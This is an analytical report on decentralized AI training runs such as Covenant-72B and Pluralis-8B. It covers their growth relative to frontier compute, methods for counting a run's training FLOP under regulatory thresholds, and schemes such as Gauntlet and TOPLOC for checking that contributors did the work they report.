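Other projects also concentrate on post-training. Nous Research post-trained Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, the network it built for Consilience. Psyche uses otherwise idle hardware and coordinates it through the Solana blockchain, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. The startup Gensyn runs a reinforcement learning project called RL Swarm. Covenant AI has separate platforms for pre-training (Templar, where it trained Covenant-72B) and reinforcement learning (Grail), according to its *Checkpoint-One*.

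Decentralized runs that start from open-weight models add little compute of their own, but the models they start from can have more training compute behind them than anything a decentralized network has produced. Meta used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train LLaMA-2-70B, which is free to download. A group that fine-tuned it over a weekend would have a model with nearly twice the total compute of Covenant-72B. If each model's total includes the compute used to train the model it started from, the largest totals will therefore tend to belong to projects that did very little training.

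### Claims and plans

The largest model that anyone claims to have trained this way has 107 billion parameters. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release of 24 March 2026 that it had trained DiLoCoX-107B in July 2025, using technology it developed with the telecom operator China Mobile. That would make the model 48 percent larger than Covenant-72B and eight months older.

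This should count as a company claim for now. 0G Labs gave no token count, so nobody can calculate the compute, and a very large model trained on little text may have needed less compute than INTELLECT-1. The company promised to publish weights and benchmarks only after retraining the model in public, which it said had just begun. It described the research as peer-reviewed but named only a preprint server, where papers appear without peer review. It also called its 1 gigabit-per-second links "standard consumer bandwidth," although they are about 17 times faster than the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI uses.

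CrowdGPT, a community project, is at the other end of the scale. It has published an untrained model of about 658 million parameters. The project generated random weights from a fixed seed and posted them with checksums so that participants can confirm they are starting from the same file. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* also gives a parameter count of 502 million. The model's listed dimensions add up to 658 million, but the listed file sizes fit 502 million. The smaller number may be left over from an earlier version with a smaller vocabulary. A compute estimate based on the wrong count would be off by about 30 percent.

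Project Tapestry has more institutional support. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, wants universities, companies and governments to train a common model while each keeps its data at home. On 1 September 2026 it published its first results, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States that exchanged only weights. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that merging half as often, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. This is surprising because DiLoCo's machines could go hundreds of steps between merges with little loss in quality. One reason may be that each Tapestry site had its own data, which would make the copies diverge more. The Indian site also had faster hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its partner.

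The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* may both continue training an existing open-weight model and train new models from scratch. According to its technical website, one working group is responsible for choosing the open-weight model to start from and planning a later move to models that the consortium owns. Under the roadmap, the consortium would train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and start a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 at the earliest, if enough compute, data and money are available. The AI Alliance says that no single authority controls a run, but its operating model also calls for "centralized technical integration." Tapestry should be much easier to account for than a network of anonymous volunteers because its members are known institutions and their updates are combined in a central place.

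### Is the growth continuing?

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest decentralized projects had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute at the frontier was growing 5-fold a year. Decentralized training was therefore gaining by a factor of 4 each year, and since 4⁵ is about 1,000, it would close its thousandfold gap in around five years. (Epoch AI says five and a half.)

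The growth rate looks less dramatic given how small the first runs were. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs through 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by the 600,000-fold growth gives a starting point of 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single A100 chip can do in under an hour at its rated speed. Growing 20-fold a year from there is easy, since the first few steps require only renting a few more machines.

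Newer runs have grown more slowly. Prime Intellect published its report on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant-72B followed 15 months later with eight times the compute. That is a little over 5-fold a year, about the same as at the frontier, so the gap would stay about the same. At the earlier rate of 20-fold a year, the largest run of March 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times what Covenant-72B used. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and a bigger project could bring the field back to the earlier one. Pluralis-8B is also weak evidence of a slowdown. It was smaller than INTELLECT-1, but Pluralis deliberately restricted it to small cards to test the system under the hardest conditions, and it also admitted only about 60 contributors at a time.

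The slower growth in compute does not seem to be due to bandwidth. Epoch AI had calculated that better compression would let developers train a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. Under the usual scaling rule, developers increase the number of training tokens in proportion to the model's size, so a model eight times larger would use 64 times the compute. Covenant-72B was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, but the team trained it on almost the same number of tokens, so the compute rose only eightfold.

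Training Covenant-72B on more text would have required more chips or more time. The network processed about 200 million tokens per 21-minute round, which works out to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, the whole run needed about 81 days without pauses, and a run with 64 times INTELLECT-1's compute would have taken almost two years. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a much higher speed for the same network, 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would have finished Covenant-72B in six days. The reason for the difference is unclear. If the run's published settings are right, the gap between the network and the largest data centers was larger than the factor of 300 that Epoch AI reported.

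### Who would supply the hardware

Covenant AI had trouble finding enough contributors, probably because each one needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which few individuals own. Around the middle of the run, the team saw that it would need more steps than planned to get through all its text with the participants it had, so it stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule.

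Pluralis asked for one good graphics card, and its 60 places filled within two days and stayed full. *Agora* reports 3.3 million requests to join, of which Pluralis's system rejected 99.98 percent, mostly because the run was full. But those requests came from software that retried repeatedly, from only 612 distinct internet addresses. Of these, 208 got in at some point, typically after a wait of several hours. So demand exceeded the available places, but only by hundreds of people.

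Accepting everyone would not have solved the problem, because more copies of the same stage drift further apart between averaging rounds. Pluralis left the last stage of its model as the bottleneck because it expected the slower learning to outweigh the gain from extra machines. DiLoCo has a similar weakness. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Each further eightfold increase would presumably reduce effective compute by another third, so a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times the FLOP of a centralized one to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested that extrapolation at anything like this scale.

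### Two ceilings

Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how large a decentralized network could become. The lower estimate comes from Folding@home, where volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is in the range of GPT-4's training compute and twice the European Union's threshold.

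Kryś and colleagues mention the same precedent, Folding@home, but warn against converting its operations directly into AI training because the workloads are very different. Machines in Folding@home can work on separate simulations, while machines that train one model have to keep combining their results. The hardware in the Pluralis run achieved 24 percent of its rated speed. If a network with Folding@home's peak speed managed the same share, 100 days would yield 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

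However, graphics cards have become much faster. Folding@home had about 280,000 of them at its peak, and by the figures in Kryś and colleagues each contributed around 8 trillion operations per second. The cards that people brought to Pluralis-8B are rated at more than 300 trillion, at the lower precision that AI training allows. Running 280,000 of those at 24 percent of rated speed for 100 days would yield nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate from Folding@home is therefore too low if we take the number of volunteers as the precedent, and too high if we take the speed. The number of volunteers is harder to believe, because Folding@home had more than 450 cards for every address that applied to join Pluralis-8B, and many of its volunteers had ordinary cards with too little memory for that run.

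The higher estimate comes from Bitcoin, whose network pays people to run specialized computers. Epoch AI estimates that the network's equipment cost about $30 billion, based on the network's size and the cost of building each unit. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so this is an estimate of how much investment a decentralized network can attract when it pays its contributors. Covenant AI's system does pay contributors, but Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the best-known decentralized training startups had raised a total of about $145 million, half of one percent of the Bitcoin figure.

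The world has enough hardware for larger decentralized runs. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and the largest single data center has less than 2 percent of them. Covenant-72B used about one in 50,000. Nobody knows how many of the world's AI chips are idle at a given moment, or how many of their owners would lend them to strangers.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could support runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025, and that the fast growth could last another 3 to 6 years. These estimates don't fit together well if runs grow 20-fold a year, because they would then be 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years. At the 5-fold annual rate between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, that growth would take 2.4 and 5.3 years, which is closer to Epoch AI's 3 to 6 years. At either rate, Epoch AI's forecast that decentralized runs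 won't reach the frontier this decade seems right, because frontier runs are growing too.

The European threshold stays fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP even as frontier training runs grow. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach it. If the compute used in the largest decentralized run grows 20-fold a year, a run will reach the threshold in spring 2027. At 5-fold a year, one will reach it in early 2028. A group that starts from a large enough released model could reach it sooner if the compute used to train that model is included in the total.

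## Measuring the compute of a run

No instrument directly counts the operations in a training run, so people have to calculate the number from the model, from the hardware and the hours it ran, or from the training software's records. These methods count slightly different things, and for a decentralized run their results can differ several-fold.

### From the model

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute C using only the parameter count N and the token count D. It doesn't require knowing who owned the chips or how often they dropped out, so it is the most convenient method for a run whose participants don't know each other. But it estimates only the arithmetic that training requires, and the machines may have done more.

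The formula leaves out attention, the step in which each layer compares every token with the other tokens in its sequence. With n tokens in a sequence and layers of width d, attention takes up to 12 × n × d operations per token in each layer, counting the forward and backward passes. Pluralis-8B has 32 layers of width 5,120 and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so attention adds up to 8 billion operations per token to the 52 billion from 6N, or about 16 percent. Covenant-72B was trained on shorter sequences and has many more parameters, so attention adds less than 4 percent.

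Recomputation can matter more. A chip may lack the memory to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, so some systems discard them and run the forward pass again. Pluralis's workers always did this, according to *Agora*. Recomputation raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8 without changing the resulting model. A rule therefore has to specify whether to count the operations the algorithm needs or those the chips execute.

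N and D can also be hard to determine. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, but the restriction that lets Pluralis compress its messages also shrinks many of the matrices. Written out in full, the same model would have about 12 billion parameters, and using that number raises 6ND by 40 percent. Multiplying steps by batch size by sequence length can overstate D. The first stage of Covenant-72B's fine-tuning had 36,500 steps with 256 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, which gives 38 billion tokens. Both stages together had 14.8 billion, because most of the conversations were much shorter than the limit.

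### From hardware and hours

An inspector who can see the machines can use a different formula:

compute = number of chips × rated speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in useful training arithmetic. The other three numbers are easy to find for a run in a data center, but in a decentralized run they change from hour to hour, and only someone who logged every arrival and departure can add them up. Pluralis counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days.

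Utilization is hard to guess from outside. In a stable part of the Pluralis run, the machines in the first stage of the model reached 38.9 percent of their rated speed, while those in the five middle stages, where volunteers could join, reached 19 to 22 percent. The average was 24.2 percent. The cards' activity monitors showed them as busy 54 percent of the time, which would have misled an inspector because a card can be busy while doing arithmetic far below full speed.

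Counting hours can also overstate a contributor's work. A newcomer to the Pluralis run usually started with outdated weights, so it spent 400 steps receiving updates before it processed any text. At the run's usual pace of about 50 seconds per step, that took five and a half hours. Rated speed is also a poor guide to how much each contributor did. Nvidia's L40S, rated at 362 trillion operations per second, processed an average of 108 batches per minute, while the RTX PRO 6000, rated at 504 trillion, averaged 95. The L40S cards tended to have faster connections, which probably explains part of the difference. Crediting contributors by rated speed would have given RTX PRO 6000 owners nearly 60 percent too much credit relative to L40S owners.

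A chip can't exceed its rated speed, so a run's hardware sets an upper limit on its compute. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. An average of 24.4 contributors were active in each round, and each had to bring at least eight B200 chips. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the minimum hardware could reach at most 4.4 × 10¹⁷, about half of Epoch's figure. Either many contributors brought far more than the minimum, or the figure is the rated capacity with 8-bit numbers, which a B200 processes twice as fast. The second explanation seems more likely because it gives almost exactly Epoch's figure.

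### From the run's own records

Software that coordinates training among strangers has to record each participant's work, if only to pay them or to know when a batch is complete. Someone with access to these records can estimate the run's compute in FLOP by adding up the tokens processed and multiplying by 6N, where N is the model's number of parameters.

The three large permissionless runs left different records. Covenant-72B had its contributors' uploaded files, and INTELLECT-2 had its shared ledger. In the Pluralis run, each worker reported once a minute how many batches it had processed. Machines also registered in a shared directory, but their entries expired unless renewed. The only lasting record of who was present is a series of regular snapshots of the directory, taken by a monitoring program at Pluralis. The monitor was offline from 18 May until outsiders joined, but little was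 lost because only Pluralis's own machines were running then.

Someone has to store the records, and a full archive of the files submitted for Covenant-72B would take up about 300 terabytes (24.4 files of 2 GB in each of 6,190 rounds). A ledger would therefore more likely keep a list of the files. Records also depend on definitions that engineers chose for other reasons. Pluralis's count, for example, leaves out the text that newcomers processed while they warmed up their optimizers. The omission was small, since the stages that took in newcomers finished at most 540 steps out of 60,000 behind the others by their own count.

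All of this assumes that the records are truthful, which is a separate problem. Still, only truthful records show how the work was divided among contributors and how much of it the system discarded.

### Covenant-72B

The following totals are arithmetic from the settings in *Covenant-72B*. None is a figure that the team itself reports.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ |
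| Model, with rejected work | the same × 24.4 ÷ 16.9 | up to 6.9 × 10²³ |
| Records, accepted work only | 6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million tokens × 16.9 contributors × 6,190 rounds | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Hardware, at 30 percent utilization | 135 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per second × 86 days × 0.3 | 6.8 × 10²³ |

The gap between 4.8 and 6.9 comes from contributors whose work the validator rejected. An average round had 24.4 active contributors, and the validator accepted work from only 16.9 of them. If the others did as much training, the network used 44 percent more compute than went into the model. The 44 percent is an upper limit, because some of them may have copied another contributor's file or done only part of their share.

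Even when the records cover only accepted work, they give a token count 12 percent higher than the published one. Each contributor was supposed to process 11.8 million tokens per round, and the last pre-training checkpoint has the step number 6,190. With an average of 16.9 contributors, the total is 1.23 trillion tokens instead of the published 1.1 trillion. Slower contributors may not have finished all their steps in the 20 minutes allowed for computing in each round. The validator could also assign the same text to several contributors, and the published total may count that text only once. A 12 percent error hardly matters for a compute cap unless the run is very close to the cap.

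The hardware's rated speed can be used to check whether the published settings are plausible. To process 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, a contributor had to perform 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is 24 percent of the rated speed of eight B200s and almost the same utilization as in the Pluralis run. A result above 100 percent would have shown that at least one published setting was wrong. An inspector who didn't know the token count and assumed 30 percent utilization, as Epoch AI does for data centers, would have overestimated the compute in the model by about 40 percent.

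### Pluralis-8B

For Pluralis-8B the organizer published its own measurement, 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. The other totals are again arithmetic, from the figures in *Agora*.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 × 8.6 billion parameters × 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Model, with attention | the same + 8 billion operations per token | 3.0 × 10²² |
| Model, with the repeated forward pass | 8 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion | 3.4 × 10²² |
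| Hardware at full rated speed | 500 billion tokens ÷ 4.2 tokens per trillion operations | 1.2 × 10²³ |

Pluralis's measurement is within about 3 percent of the total that includes attention. The figure therefore probably leaves out the repeated forward pass, although the company describes the figure as compute performed.

The last row is 4.6 times the first. It measures the compute the cards could have done if they had always run at full speed, because the 4.2 comes from dividing about 170,000 tokens per second by the "pooled" compute. *Agora* defines pooled compute as the sum of the cards' rated speeds. The cards actually ran at 24.2 percent of those speeds, which accounts for a factor of 4.1. The remaining difference, about 12 percent, is roughly what attention would add.

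If a ledger records pooled hardware capacity as work done, Pluralis-8B appears to have used twice as much compute as INTELLECT-1, when it used less than half as much by the 6ND estimate (6 × parameters × training tokens). The pooled figure is still valid as a record of hardware capacity, so each entry needs to state whether it measures capacity or work done.

### What a rule should include

The tables leave open several choices that measurement cannot settle. For Covenant-72B, the largest is whether to count rejected work. The organizers rejected some of this work deliberately, because they accepted at most 20 contributions per round and wanted a few contributors in reserve to replace anyone who left. Counting all submitted work would prevent the relabeling that worries Casper and colleagues.

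In a permissionless run, however, counting everything lets outsiders use up the organizer's allowance. Anyone could flood the validator with worthless files, and each would count as 11.8 million tokens of training even if the sender had done none. It seems better to count only accepted work towards the cap and list rejected work separately, so that a regulator can notice if it grows suspiciously large. Some of the training behind a rejected file may still have reached the model in another round, though, because SparseLoCo saves unsent changes for later.

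Duplicated work is easier to account for. If two contributors train on the same text and the validator accepts both files, both have changed the model, so D should count the text twice. D should therefore mean tokens processed rather than distinct tokens in the data set. It is less clear how to count repeated attempts. When a worker fails partway through a batch, Pluralis's software can retry with another worker, and no token count includes the lost work.

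Whether trial runs and comparison runs count toward a compute limit depends on what the limit covers. Pluralis's comparison run on a dedicated cluster used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by 6ND (27,000 steps), or 45 percent as much as the main run. None of that compute went into Pluralis-8B, so a limit on the compute for one model would exclude it, but a limit on a developer's total compute would include it.

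How much compute validators use depends on how they check contributions. Covenant's validator tested some contributors by measuring the model's error on a small amount of text before and after applying their changes. It did this once with text the contributor was supposed to have used and once with other text, so each file of changes took four forward passes to check. If each pass covered 100,000 tokens (a made-up figure), checking a file would take about 1 percent as many operations as producing it, and a rule could safely ignore that.

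Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2's validators can check an answer up to 100 times faster than a contributor can generate it. Checking is faster because a validator processes all the tokens of a finished answer at once, whereas the contributor has to generate them one after another. Both take about 2 operations per parameter per token, so validators that checked every answer would perform about as many operations as the contributors. They can avoid most of this by checking a random sample. Full checking would add substantially to the run's compute if it is measured in FLOP, but very little if it is measured in chip-hours.

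In reinforcement learning, the measured compute depends most on whether it includes rollouts. INTELLECT-2's contributors used about 4.5 times as much compute to generate rollouts as the central cluster used to update the model (Epoch AI gives the ratio as 4). If only the updates count as training, the total leaves out more than four-fifths of the run's compute. Some rollouts never reached the trainer, because the system usually rejected those from an outdated version of the model, and it discarded groups with identical scores.

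The amount of waste depends on what the ratio of 4.5 compares. The central cluster needed 6 to 8 operations per parameter to train on each token, while generating a token takes 2. If the ratio compares operations, the contributors must have generated between 13 and 18 tokens for every token the cluster used. That would be a surprising amount of waste, so the ratio may instead compare hardware capacity, which generation uses inefficiently. There is similar uncertainty about the pooled compute in the Pluralis run.

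There is a good case for counting rollouts, even discarded ones. They produce the signal that the model learns from, and discarding the uninformative groups is part of the method. Generating rollouts also moves work away from the central cluster, as Epoch AI points out, so ignoring them would give developers a reason to move even more. But it is hard to decide where to stop counting. A company might save the answers its chatbot gave to customers last year and train on them now. The compute used to generate those answers would then become training compute, although it was ordinary use of the model at the time.

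Synthetic text poses the same problem for pre-training. Other models generated about 20 percent of the text in the last phase of Covenant-72B's pre-training, and the totals above leave out the operations used to generate it. The omission is tiny in this case because the synthetic text came to only about 3 billion tokens. Even if a 70-billion-parameter model had generated all of it, including those operations would raise the run's total by less than 0.1 percent.

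### Raw and effective compute

So far we have counted raw compute, which is the number of operations a run performs. Effective compute is the amount an efficient centralized run would need to reach the same quality. For a decentralized run, effective compute is usually smaller than raw compute.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how much quality DiLoCo loses when more machines take part. They trained models of seven sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight copies of the model. For each size, every run had the same number of tokens, so the raw compute was the same, and the team tuned the settings separately for each method. The copies synchronized every 30 steps. These are the losses on text that the models had not seen, for four of the sizes (lower is better):

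| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

The differences in loss are small, but even large increases in compute lower the loss only slightly. We can convert a difference in loss into a difference in compute by comparing model sizes. With one copy, the 1.3-billion-parameter run used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reached a loss of 2.451, and the 2.4-billion-parameter run used 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reached 2.317. With eight copies, the larger model reached 2.351. Interpolating between the two one-copy runs, reaching that loss with one copy would take about 5.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Going from one copy to eight therefore raised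 the loss as much as dividing the compute by about 1.4 would. The same calculation for the 550-million-parameter model gives about 1.5, the figure Epoch AI also draws from these results.

Epoch AI extends this factor to 10,000 machines and arrives at a sixfold efficiency loss. The table suggests this could be too high, because the penalty for using many copies shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, the smallest model ended up 3.9 percent worse than with data parallelism, but the 2.4-billion-parameter model only 1.1 percent worse. If the factor stayed at 1.4 for each eightfold increase in machines, the efficiency loss at 10,000 machines would be about fourfold. The estimate could also be too low, because each doubling of the copies seems to do more harm than the one before. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, successive doublings raised the loss by 0.006, 0.009 and 0.019. If every further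 doubling did as much harm as the last one, the efficiency loss at 10,000 machines would be more than eightfold.

For Covenant-72B's 16.9 contributors, a factor of 1.5 per eightfold increase would divide the compute by 1.7, leaving an effective 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is probably too low. The run used SparseLoCo instead of DiLoCo, the model was 30 times larger than the largest in the table, and it did about as well as K2, which was trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP on an ordinary cluster. Still, depending on the definition, the same run could defensibly be recorded as 2.8, 4.8 or 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

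The case for capping effective compute rather than raw compute is that a cap is meant to limit what models can do. A raw cap treats wasteful and efficient runs as equally dangerous, so it would stop a network of volunteers at a weaker model than a company could build in a data center with the same allowance. Effective compute could also account for better algorithms, so the cap wouldn't loosen every year as methods improve.

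But effective compute depends on what we compare the run with. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with a single copy beat ordinary data parallelism at every size they tested, and that with two copies it was slightly ahead for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. DiLoCo also came out ahead when they trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. These runs have more effective than raw compute when compared with ordinary data parallelism, but the run with two copies has less when compared with single-copy DiLoCo. Every improvement in centralized training would change the reference again, so the entries for models finished years ago would change too.

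Nobody can know the effective compute of a large run without training a comparable model centrally, which can cost nearly as much as the run itself. An organizer near the limit would also have an incentive to claim that its network was especially inefficient, so that much less compute counted against the limit. Raw compute is less meaningful, but an organizer can calculate it before starting and others can check it afterwards. It will usually overstate the quality of a model from a decentralized run, so a cap based on it would err on the side of caution. Raw compute therefore seems the better unit for a cap, with effective compute more useful for judging whether decentralized models are catching up.

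### When only the weights are public

If someone publishes only a model file, an outsider can determine N exactly by counting the numbers in the file. For Covenant-72B, N is 72,747,327,488. The count can still be misleading, because a developer could multiply out the compressed matrices of a model like Pluralis-8B and publish a file with 12 billion parameters, though an analyst who examined the matrices would probably notice.

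The model file doesn't contain D, the number of training tokens. Training changes the values of the parameters but not how many there are, so a model trained on a billion tokens takes up as much space as one trained on a trillion. The usual fallback is to assume 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that scaling research had found to be the best use of a fixed compute budget and that Charles and colleagues used for their models. Covenant-72B had 15 tokens per parameter, so this rule would overestimate its compute by about a third. Pluralis-8B had 58, so the estimate would be about a third of the true figure. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter, and the rule would underestimate its compute by a factor of 14.

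Test scores aren't enough to determine the token count D, because they also depend on the kind of text the model was trained on. Covenant-72B's score on the MMLU exam questions rose from 62.5 to 67.1 percent in the last phase of its pre-training, which added only 1.3 percent to the tokens. If the run started from another developer's weights, even a correct guess at D would cover both developers' training, and the file alone doesn't show how much each did.

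## Checking what contributors report

Contributors to an open run may have reasons to report more work than they did. Covenant-72B paid its contributors in cryptocurrency, so a stranger could try to earn some by copying another contributor's update or uploading random numbers. Contributors may also run faulty software without noticing. Open runs therefore need checks, and anyone adding up a run's compute would like to reuse the results. But the organizer wants to avoid rewarding work that nobody did, while a compute cap fails if contributors did work that nobody recorded.

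### Scoring updates by their usefulness

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the system that later selected the contributions to Covenant-72B. They first used it for Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that strangers trained over 20,000 rounds. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The validator runs cheap tests on many contributors. Each one must upload its update within a short window, in the right format, along with a few of its model's weights. These show whether its copy has fallen more than about three updates out of step with the official model.
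2. The validator picks a few contributors at random (five per round for Templar-1B) and applies each one's update separately to the current model. It measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that contributor.
4. It ranks the contributors it has just tested and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as chess ratings change after a tournament.
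5. It combines the ratings with the results of step 3, sets the payments, and selects the top contributors (15 for Templar-1B), whose updates go into the model.

The score in step 2 is

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where L is the loss, θ the current weights, Δ the contributor's update and β a small step size. If an update lowers the loss on random text from 2.500 to 2.498, it scores 0.002. Suppose the same update lowers the loss on the assigned text from 2.500 to 2.496, which gives 0.004. The larger improvement suggests that the contributor really trained on that text. Someone who copied an update made from other text should do no better on the assigned text than on random text. One comparison is too noisy to settle this, so Gauntlet keeps a running average of which text improved more. Each failed test in step 1 also cuts this average by a quarter.

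Gauntlet uses ranks because the order of contributors within a round is more stable than their raw scores, which vary a lot from round to round even when a contributor changes nothing. Payment rises faster than the score, so somebody with ten graphics cards earns more by entering them as one strong contributor than as ten weak ones. The number of contributors is therefore a poor guide to the amount of hardware.

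A single enormous update could still wreck the model before its sender's rating fell. According to *Covenant-72B*, the run guarded against this by scaling updates relative to their median norm. The norm measures an update's overall size. If most updates had a norm of about 1 and one had a norm of 50, scaling would keep the large one from outweighing the rest. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful updates can still get through if the scores don't detect them.

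### Useful updates and unknown compute

Gauntlet can show that an update was useful and probably came from training on the right text, but not how much training went into it. The standard script for Templar-1B processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, or 120 billion tokens for 15 contributors over 20,000 rounds. But contributors could change the script, and the rounds were long enough for a single H100 to process more. Lidin and colleagues, who organized the run, could not measure how much text each contributor had used, so they give a range of 100 to 200 billion tokens for the whole run, which is 7 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by 6ND.

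The ratings respond to compute. In a simulation, a contributor who processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one who processed 400,000. But a contributor can also move up by choosing better training settings. The ratings also only compare contributors with one another, so if all of them doubled their compute, the ranks would stay the same.

Templar-1B learned faster in the first half of its run than a centrally trained comparison model that processed the standard amount of text. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors used more data or improved their settings. This was good for the model, but because the payments encouraged contributors to do more training than the standard settings imply, an accountant who relied on those settings could undercount the compute that a cap is meant to limit.

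### Admission to a run

Pluralis relied heavily on checking contributors before they joined. A service called the Authorizer tested whether a machine had enough memory and bandwidth, whether other machines could reach it, and whether it ran an unmodified version of the company's software. It also required each machine to authenticate itself, so that Pluralis could bar it later. The Authorizer then issued a signed credential, which other machines could check without contacting Pluralis. The credential soon expired, and Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing it.

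These checks show that an approved machine was connected and apparently ran the right program, but not that it did any training. *Agora* acknowledges that the operator has no privileged channel for confirming this once a machine has joined. The operator has to rely on what the machines report about themselves and on the directory they use to find one another. Signatures on the reports prevent one machine from posing as another, but a machine can still sign a false report.

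The pipeline's design does allow a cross-check, because every piece of text has to pass through all seven stages and the reported token totals should be about the same for each. If the contributors in one middle stage exaggerated, their total would be higher than the totals for the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran itself. This would protect an accountant against dishonest contributors, but not against a dishonest organizer.

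Repeating a contributor's calculation would be much harder, because the weights in different copies of a stage diverge between averaging rounds. An inspector would need the weights the contributor's worker had at the time of the calculation, but Agora saved checkpoints only every 500 steps.

### Checking rollouts with TOPLOC

Each contributor to INTELLECT-2 had to run a specified version of the model on specified problems, so Prime Intellect could check their work more strictly by having a validator repeat the calculation. But two graphics cards rarely get exactly the same results. They may add a long list of numbers in different orders, and because each addition involves rounding, the order can change the total.

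*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing only the largest numbers, which rounding affects least. Once every 32 tokens while the model writes an answer, the contributor's software records the 128 values farthest from zero in the last layer's output, and their positions. To save space, it finds the one polynomial of degree 127 or less that passes through these 128 points and sends only the coefficients. These take 258 bytes, whereas the full outputs for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 262 kilobytes.

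The validator then feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest values, and compares them with what the polynomial gives at those positions. A computer stores each value as a power of two and some further digits. At most 38 of the 128 values may differ in the power of two, and the rest must agree closely in their digits. In the tests, honest calculations on different cards and with different software had at most 28 mismatched powers of two. A changed prompt produced at least 67, even when only a few words differed, and a different model produced at least 125. The researchers chose the limit of 38 after seeing some of these results, so their record of no errors is a little weaker as evidence, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

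Jaghouar and colleagues report that producing the proofs slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by only about 1 percent. The proof for a 10,000-token answer takes up about 81 kilobytes, twice as much as the text. With cryptographic proofs, the validator wouldn't have to run the model at all, but they were far too slow in early 2025. Ong and colleagues cite a method that needs 986 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and another 18 days to check.

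TOPLOC provides evidence of correct execution, and in this case we can calculate the compute from it. An accepted answer of 10,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 32 billion × 10,000 operations, or 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. TOPLOC alone can't distinguish an answer the large model wrote from one that a smaller model wrote and the large model only read. Prime Intellect's validators therefore also examined the probability the large model assigned to each chosen token, because these probabilities follow a different pattern when another model wrote the answer. This kind of cheating barely changes the operation count, because reading a token takes the large model about as many operations as writing one.

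The validators also checked that contributors hadn't picked easy problems. The software chose the problems from a seed based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of answers already submitted, so anyone with the same information could repeat the selection.

An outside accountant would still have to trust the organizer for part of the compute total. The validators ran on trusted machines, and TOPLOC doesn't cover the central cluster's share. To repeat the checks on the contributors' share, the accountant would need the answers, the proofs and the version of the model that produced each answer. The servers that distributed the model kept only its last five versions, because the run no longer needed older ones.

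### Settling disputes by re-running one operation

To check training itself, Gensyn developed a system called Verde, which Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues described in 2025. Two or more contractors do the same training job and keep fingerprints of their intermediate results. If the results agree, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee finds the first operation on which the contractors disagree, re-runs only that operation, and rejects the contractor who got it wrong.

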